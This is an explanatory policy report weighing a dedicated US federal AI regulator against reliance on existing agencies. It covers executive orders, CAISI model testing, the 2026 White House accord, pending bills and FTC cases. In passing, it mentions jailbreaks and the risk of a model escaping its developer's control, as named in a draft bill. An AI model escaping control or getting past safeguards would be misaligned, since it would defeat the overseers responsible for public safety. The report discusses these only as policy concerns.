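# Should the United States create a dedicated federal AI regulator or rely on existing agencies?

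## The possible arrangements and how AI is overseen now

The United States has no dedicated artificial intelligence (AI) regulator, meaning a federal body, either standing alone or inside a department, whose main job is to oversee AI. Sectoral regulators, which each oversee one industry or one kind of harm, deal with AI only within those areas. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with it when a company sells software that reads medical scans, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does when a company misleads customers about a chatbot. Since 2023, legislators, companies and researchers have disagreed about whether this is enough or whether the country needs a dedicated regulator. Congress has not settled the matter, but in early December 2026 it had three bills before it that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*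 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The phrase "AI regulator" covers bodies with very different powers, and a good deal of the dispute is really about the powers.

### What a regulator can do, and when

A federal agency can act against a company only with powers that Congress has given it by statute. The mildest of these is enforcement after harm, in which the agency investigates a company, finds that it has broken an existing law, and sues or settles. This works for AI even without a law that mentions AI, because laws against fraud, for example, also cover fraud committed with a chatbot. The drawbacks are that the agency acts only after the harm has occurred, and the outcome binds only the company in the case.

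Rulemaking, which comes earlier, is when Congress lets an agency issue binding general rules. The agency publishes a proposal, collects comments, explains its final choice and often has to defend it in court, which can take years. Once the rule is in place, every company it covers must follow it, but none needs permission before releasing a product.

A licensing law requires a company to get government permission before it develops or releases a product. The company must satisfy the regulator, whereas in enforcement the government must prove its case. Delay also works against the company, because the product stays off the market until the agency acts. Licensing is therefore the only power that holds a product back by default, and it gives officials the most say over which companies reach the market and when.

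A President cannot create any of these powers by executive order. Such an order instructs federal agencies, and it binds a private company only where a statute already gives the President or an agency power over that company. Otherwise the government has to ask, and it has mostly asked AI companies to let it test their models.

Lawmakers must also choose whether to regulate the uses of AI, the models or the companies that develop them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a debate between people who favor regulating uses and people who favor regulating models. Defenders of use-based rules argue that they leave developers free to experiment without licences and numerous technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves prefer rules for large developers as companies. The choice affects who should regulate, because sectoral regulators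 oversee uses almost by definition, while no existing agency is an obvious candidate to regulate models or their developers.

### Four arrangements

The options on offer run from no new body at all to a new commission.

| Arrangement | How it works | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing agencies alone | Each agency applies its own statutes to AI in its own field | FDA review of diagnostic software |
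| Existing agencies with a hub | The agencies keep all the legal powers; a central body tests models, drafts voluntary standards and shares what it learns | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department |
| A regulatory office inside a department | Congress gives an office its own powers over AI developers, under a cabinet secretary | The bills before Congress in December 2026 |
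| A standalone commission | Several commissioners outside any department write rules and perhaps grant licences | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for reactors |

The President can set up a hub without Congress, but a regulatory office or a commission with powers over companies needs a statute. The main legal divide is therefore between a hub and a regulatory office, even though a hub could become a regulatory office overnight with the same staff. A bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, is close to that line. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the draft would write CAISI into law and empower it to develop standards and oversee outside audits.

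A commission used to be more independent of the President than an office, because Congress tried to protect commissioners from dismissal at will. The Supreme Court ended that protection for most such agencies in June 2026, so the arrangements in the last two rows now differ less. None of the four would replace the sectoral regulators. A new commission could license frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) while the FDA continued to clear medical software.

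### Four cases

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and it keeps placing women near the bottom. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids sex discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a program ranks the applicants. A rejected applicant can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates, tries to settle and can sue a private employer. This process starts only after the harm has happened. Congress never gave the Commission power to issue binding rules on what counts as discrimination under Title VII or to approve hiring software. The process also depends on an applicant suspecting the software, and few applicants ever see how it ranked them.

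The FTC handles deceptive chatbots under a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices that covers most industries. Companies don't need the FTC's permission to launch a chatbot, but if one advertises its chatbot as equal to a licensed therapist without evidence, the agency can investigate, sue and obtain an order. The company risks heavy penalties if it later breaks that order. The FTC can also write rules against deceptive practices, but Congress added extra procedural requirements for doing so in the 1970s, and the agency has mostly acted case by case.

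The law treats diagnostic devices differently. A company generally needs the FDA's clearance or approval before it can sell software for finding tumours on scans. For most moderate-risk devices, it must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices require evidence that they are safe and effective. This is licensing by a sectoral regulator, so existing agencies can license AI where Congress has told them to license the product that contains it. But the FDA reviews a device for its intended use and has no general authority over a chatbot that a doctor consults on a phone.

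The last case, a frontier model that can find software flaws, is real. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and withheld it from the public over safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had given access to only a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and had added another 150 organizations by June 2. Anthropic made those choices itself. No statute sets a general requirement that an agency approve such a model before release. Someone who uses one to break into a computer commits a crime, but prosecution again comes after the harm, and it targets the intruder. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did apply export controls to Mythos, using a statute that Congress wrote for goods and technology going abroad.

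### Acting without a new regulator

Two presidents have tried to use existing agencies to fill the gap around frontier models. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, assigned tasks across the government. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, from the policy database AGORA, classes the order as aimed mainly at government rather than the private sector. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, counts two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies in the order. For the better-known one, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to direct the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. This requirement could compel disclosure, but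 it gave no official the power to delay a release or demand a fix.

The same push led the Commerce Department to set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk.

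Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his new term, in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The institute remained, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*, the renamed body would still write guidance, work with industry on voluntary standards and test models for national security risks.

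On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines the testing. Developers provide models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, including in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. It has extensive access, but it cannot require developers to provide that access or to change or delay a model because of a finding. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" and does not say how often findings led developers to change or delay a model.

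### The order of June 2026

Mythos made the White House want to know more about new AI models. By early May, officials were weighing an order that would give the government a formal part in vetting them, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported. Sources at the leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating, in part to avoid harsher measures. An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to certain models before release. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House postponed it during an internal argument over how much oversight was too much. The June 2 version cut the period to 30 days, Akin Gump notes.

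The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a two-part process. Agencies first build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in hacking and cyber defence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The access period therefore comes before the first outside release, which may be well before the public one. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer two days or none without breaching any requirement.

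The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as a source of licensing power, but the provision does not stop them from using another statute. Export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order. A developer could not enforce the provision in court, because under another clause the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

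The order's binding requirements apply to the government. According to Akin Gump, the cybersecurity directives it requires are mandatory for civilian agencies and may reach contractors through the terms of future purchases. The order also changed which agencies lead. In May, CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact for testing. Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead on frontier models, and the Commerce Department, through NIST, is one of several offices they consult. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but would not say which companies were taking part.

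On August 3, an official confirmed that the detailed framework for developers was ready but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. In mid-October, Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. One practical drawback of doing without rulemaking is that an administration collecting voluntary promises does not have to publish the terms, while an agency normally has to publish its rules.

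It is unclear how voluntary this arrangement is. On June 26 OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview, saying the government had asked it to, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published on June 26, called the arrangement "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached much the same view. The request and OpenAI's compliance are on record, but its motive is harder to establish. Conner calls it certain that OpenAI took note of what had just happened to Anthropic. That is very plausible but remains an inference, since OpenAI had its own reasons to stay close to the White House. Either way, OpenAI had no standard to meet and no decision to appeal, both of which would have come with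 a formal government power to refuse a release.

### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with his new term for AI, with executives of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Microsoft is not among the signers, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed, but neither appears in CAISI's May announcement. A developer's commitments therefore depend on which documents it chose to sign.

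Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page accord. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now they are not legally required. Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took the bargain to be that companies would press ahead, sound optimistic and do their own policing.

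Trump followed up by creating a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI task force starts work*, reports that the task force will commission a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers and build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". However, they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and a task force cannot impose penalties of its own.

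Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, fines and expels members. It can do so because federal law requires most brokers to join and puts a government agency in charge of overseeing it. An AI organisation would lack both the membership requirement and the oversight unless Congress provided them.

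On December 3 the task force and the companies set the first deadlines under the accord, which a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls "nonbinding". By December 31 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December 31 deadline without having been audited.

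A company that missed all of the dates would break no AI law. The closest applicable law is the older one on deception, from the chatbot case. If a company falsely told its customers that an outside auditor had checked its models, the FTC could call that deception. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers and matter to their choices, and it could act only after the company had made the claim.

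## The case for a dedicated AI regulator

Supporters of a dedicated regulator are mainly concerned with general-purpose AI models. They rarely object to the FDA reviewing diagnostic software or the FTC suing over a deceptive chatbot. But one frontier model can draft a contract, advise a patient and search a bank's network for flaws, and each sectoral regulator oversees only the uses in its own industry. If the model can also help someone make a pathogen, they argue, no agency is responsible for that ability until someone uses it, and by then the harm may be under way.

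Courts cannot repair some harms. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits deter a company poorly when the damage could exceed everything it owns, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Both conditions would plausibly hold for an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer expecting them, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that copies can spread too widely to be recalled. These are good reasons to check a model before release, but they don't settle who should check it.

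Supporters argue that a dedicated regulator would bring scarce expertise together in one place. Judging whether a model could help attack a power grid takes machine-learning engineers, security specialists, a lot of computing power and early access to the model. AI companies pay such experts far more than the government does, and a dozen agencies could not each hire a team. But this argument alone supports only a shared hub, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). To justify a regulator, supporters must also argue that testers need the power to act on what they find.

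The events of 2026 added the argument that, if officials will restrict models anyway, Congress should give them a standard to apply and give companies a way to appeal. This argument attracts even people who doubt the worst scenarios. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticised the government for scrambling to respond with powers not designed for frontier AI, and with "no due process for the affected company". The export controls on Mythos are the obvious example.

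### From robots to platforms

The idea of a dedicated federal agency dates back to at least 2014, when Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a federal robotics commission in a paper for the Brookings Institution. Calo noted that after reports of Toyota cars accelerating by themselves, transport officials had to borrow NASA engineers to find out whether the electronics were to blame. His commission would mainly have advised other agencies, legislators and courts rather than regulating.

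In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and danger, set standards for them, and keep the most dangerous off the market until their developers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. Tutt argued that people cannot easily predict or explain what a learning algorithm will do, which makes it hard to assign blame when one causes harm. The comparison with drugs is weaker for general-purpose models, because a drug trial tests a stated use in a defined group of patients, and these models have no single stated use or defined group of users.

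Meanwhile, senators worried about social media proposed commissions to regulate digital platforms. Michael Bennet introduced a Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022 and, with Peter Welch, a version in May 2023 that also covered AI. It would have created a five-member commission with rulemaking powers and extra authority over the most important platforms. In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a commission that would license the largest platforms. None of these bills became law, and they were written with companies like Facebook and Google in mind. But they made the Senate familiar with the idea of a new technology commission around the time ChatGPT arrived.

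### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law in early September 2023, when they led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) contains the full text.

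The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It sets no threshold for either group. Overseeing the second group would also bring the new body into areas where other agencies already work.

To get a licence, a developer would register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. These conditions concern how the company operates. The framework does not require the body to find a particular model safe before its release, so the licence is more like a stockbroker's than a drug approval. A later bill could have added that requirement, but the framework does not go as far as Tutt's proposal.

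The body could audit companies that seek licences. The text does not specify which records auditors could see or whether they could return after a company received its licence. The body would also run a public database of AI incidents and track AI's effects on employment. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included to limit regulatory capture.

Under the senators' proposal, both the oversight body and individuals could sue companies when AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. Victims would therefore have had a remedy even if the regulator did nothing. State attorneys general might share enforcement. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

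Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. The two senators, who had first proposed a licensing body, introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, mandatory for developers whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power. The bill would bar developers from deploying such a system without taking part, but it would not let the department keep a model off the market because it tested poorly. The department would use the program to gather evidence and report to Congress on what form permanent oversight should take, with licensing among the options.

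### What the industry asked for, then and later

In 2023 the framework had unusual support from the companies it would have covered. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Blumenthal–Hawley subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that could license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the FDA's, and an agency that could recall products afterwards.

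Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the same month for a new agency to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. In September he returned to the subcommittee to endorse the senators' licensing plan. Elon Musk was less specific, telling reporters after a closed Senate meeting on AI that month that the industry needed a "referee" and comparing the job to that of the aviation and securities regulators.

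OpenAI's position changed most. In March 2025 it asked the White House for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, in return for companies voluntarily working with federal testers. That May, two years after his licensing testimony, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The hearing was about competition with China, and Trump had already revoked Biden's order. Altman had asked for licensing when it seemed possible and a common worry was that AI had no rules. By 2025 companies worried more about conflicting state rules.

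Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. According to the Center for American Progress, when the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, Altman announced it on social media as "bad news". Hashim and colleagues report that by early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Such standards are compatible with a regulator but do not require one, since companies can adopt them themselves and auditors can check them.

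In 2024 Musk backed a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models. But by September 2026 his company had signed the White House accord, and Microsoft had agreed to CAISI's voluntary testing. Marcus has been the most consistent of the four, and argued again for a dedicated agency in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*.

Anthropic initially focused on testing rather than a licensing agency. In July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, some of them run by outsiders and government experts. In 2025 the company proposed a much less demanding law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and test results. It presented transparency as a step Congress could take while testing methods were still immature.

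Anthropic's next proposal became public in October 2026, when Politico obtained a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft turned a framework the company had advocated since June into legal text.

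Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would add a general power to block releases, but officials would have to convince a court first, which they did not have to do before restricting Mythos. It would also override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic conceded this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

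### The bills

A group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, wrote the first detailed bill for a frontier AI regulator. In April 2024, Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework on extreme risks that left open whether oversight should go to a new agency, an existing department or a coordinating body. By December, Maggie Hassan had joined them and they had chosen an office in the Commerce Department.

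The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would let a federal office regulate models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office would first estimate how far a person could get toward creating such a threat without the model, then design a test of how much the model adds. The developer would run the test, notify the office that it planned to release the model and send in the results. The office could review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

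S. 5616 would have let a developer go ahead with a release if the office did not respond, so it did not quite require a license. The bill set no waiting period between notice and release, although the department could have set one by regulation. It expired when that Congress ended, two weeks after its introduction.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23 the two introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill, with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

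According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July bill divides developers into tiers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. Those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator could see the developer's internal records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

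The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days, renewable, on a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The thresholds of harm are much the same as in Anthropic's draft (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), but FRONTIER would let the government stop the model and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court first. FRONTIER would also limit officials by making this procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

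Trahan released a revised version on November 19 without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she says they are still talking. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

| Bill | Where the regulator sits | Who tests models | Does release need approval? | What it can order | Effect on state law |
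|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (December 2024) | New office in Commerce | The developer, using the office's test | No, but the developer must give notice and send results | A ban on release | No provision |
| FRONTIER, as introduced (July 2026) | New under secretary in Commerce | Developers; private evaluators also assess the very largest | No | Temporary limits on development, release or internal use | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
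| FRONTIER, as revised (November 2026) | Commerce | Independent verification organizations | No | A block on dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR (December 2026) | Commerce | Independent verification organizations | Yes | Refusal of approval; a block on dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE draft (December 2026) | Commerce, with powers for CAISI | Government evaluators inside the companies | No licence, but models must meet federal standards | A block on release, emergency halts, limits on the growth of capabilities | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

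All four proposals put the regulator in the Commerce Department. This is convenient because Commerce already houses CAISI and the bureau that runs export controls, but it departs from the independent body proposed in 2023. The AI Kill Switch Act, by two other members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

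MONITOR is the only one of the four that would require approval by default. SAFE goes further in other ways. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them even internally, which matters if the first dangerous use of a model is inside the company that built it. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI, which has so far relied on voluntary access to test models, would become one of the most powerful technology regulators in the country. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency powers would apply almost at once.

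In 2026, opinion has moved most on whether federal law should override state AI laws. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, and the July bill was aimed at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A separate Senate draft in September would have combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three current proposals would displace stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Leaving those laws in place may lose votes, because companies and many Republicans wanted a federal law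 to preempt state laws, and SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican behind it. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will expire with this Congress and need to be reintroduced in the next.

### Safety advocates and the public

Safety advocates have wanted more than disclosure from the start. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, best known for demanding a six-month pause in training the largest models, also called for new regulators dedicated to AI. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that has since closed, published a model bill under which a new federal administration would issue permits for the riskiest systems and could halt them in an emergency. MONITOR closely resembles that bill, and the pacing powers in SAFE would provide a way to slow development, as advocates had earlier demanded.

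Advocates disagree about how much to accept in the meantime. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases when FRONTIER appeared in July, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI, called the bill the strongest safety proposal to date and welcomed its narrower preemption. Others considered whether the regulator could do its job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists the new office's duties, which include licensing evaluators, reviewing every incident report, revising the coverage thresholds and advising on emergency orders. S. 5616 had at least authorized $50 million and up to 50 hires outside normal civil service pay rules. Schiff has favored a different safeguard, independent monitors working inside AI companies, and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that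 the law should require them of every company.

Polls suggest that the public supports creating a federal AI agency, although the evidence is getting old. In an early 2024 survey of about 3,600 registered voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 74% favored a new federal agency to oversee AI, including 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Respondents first read a briefing and arguments on both sides, so the result shows what people think after some reflection rather than what they would say unprompted. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed it and the rest took neither side. A newer poll, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but that finding concerns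 the pace of AI development rather than who should regulate it.

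## The case for relying on existing agencies and laws

The opponents of a dedicated AI regulator include two groups that want Congress to rely on existing agencies but want those agencies to act very differently. Consumer advocates and civil rights lawyers want the agencies to enforce existing law vigorously, with more lawsuits against AI companies and usually more staff. Free-market researchers, technology investors and many Republicans want the government to mostly leave AI companies alone. They want few new rules of any kind, and expect a new agency to write more rules to justify its existence.

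### No exemption for AI

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, is the best-known advocate of enforcing existing laws. In a New York Times essay of May 2023, Khan argued that the government had let the social media companies of the 2000s build their businesses on surveillance and should act faster on AI. The FTC (2024) quotes Khan's usual summary that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

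Speed is the main attraction of this approach. A new agency would need years to hire staff and write rules, while existing laws already apply. With a general ban on deception, lawmakers also don't have to define AI or pick a computing threshold that may soon be out of date.

In April 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) joined the FTC in this position. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, who led the four agencies, declared in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing law applies to automated systems just as it does to other practices. Each pointed to work already under way. The Bureau had told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from the rules on explaining a refusal of credit. The Civil Rights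 Division had argued in court that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening software. The EEOC had explained how disability law applies to hiring software, and the FTC had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

The Washington Examiner's *Federal agencies commit to fighting AI-powered discrimination and fraud* reports that federal agencies had concluded they had the legal tools they needed. But their joint statement has no legal force, and its signatories acknowledged that many AI systems are "black boxes", sometimes even to their developers. This opacity is a serious problem for agencies that depend on complaints, as the EEOC does for hiring software.

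### How the FTC Act works: the Rite Aid case

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without naming any technology. The chatbot case rested on deception, but a company can also violate Section 5 without deceiving anyone if its practice is unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of recovering victims' money. The agency relies mainly on orders that dictate what a company must do from then on.

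The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how far existing law can reach. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Two contractors helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, taken from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the system matched a shopper to the database, it alerted employees, who might follow the shopper, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

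Thousands of the matches were wrong. CBS News reported that in one five-day period the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single person, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. After another false match, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

The FTC argued that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition was unfair because it exposed shoppers to searches, false accusations and humiliation. Shoppers could not avoid these harms because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from revealing it. The FTC objected that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had not tracked false matches afterwards and had trained its employees badly. It did not claim that facial recognition was unlawful in itself. False matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighborhoods, and Rite Aid used the system disproportionately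 in those neighborhoods. About 80% of its stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas, according to a passage of the complaint quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The statute does not mention software, but the FTC had derived from it something close to a duty to test AI before using it on the public.

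The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to notify people it enrolled, investigate their complaints and switch the system off if it could not control the risks. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) hoped the case was "just the beginning of a trend" (EPIC, *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*, 2023).

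However, the case came eleven years after Rite Aid started using the system and three years after it stopped. The company was in bankruptcy by then, paid no fine and disputed the allegations. Because it settled, no judge decided whether using untested AI on customers is an unfair practice, and another retailer could still argue in court that it is not.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five more cases as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot was as good as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Three other cases concerned schemes that sold online shops with promises of easy income from AI. One of these, Ascend, allegedly took at least $25 million from its customers. The commissioners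 unanimously approved the DoNotPay case and the three online shop cases. AI was mostly part of the sales pitch, and the FTC has pursued get-rich-quick schemes for decades.

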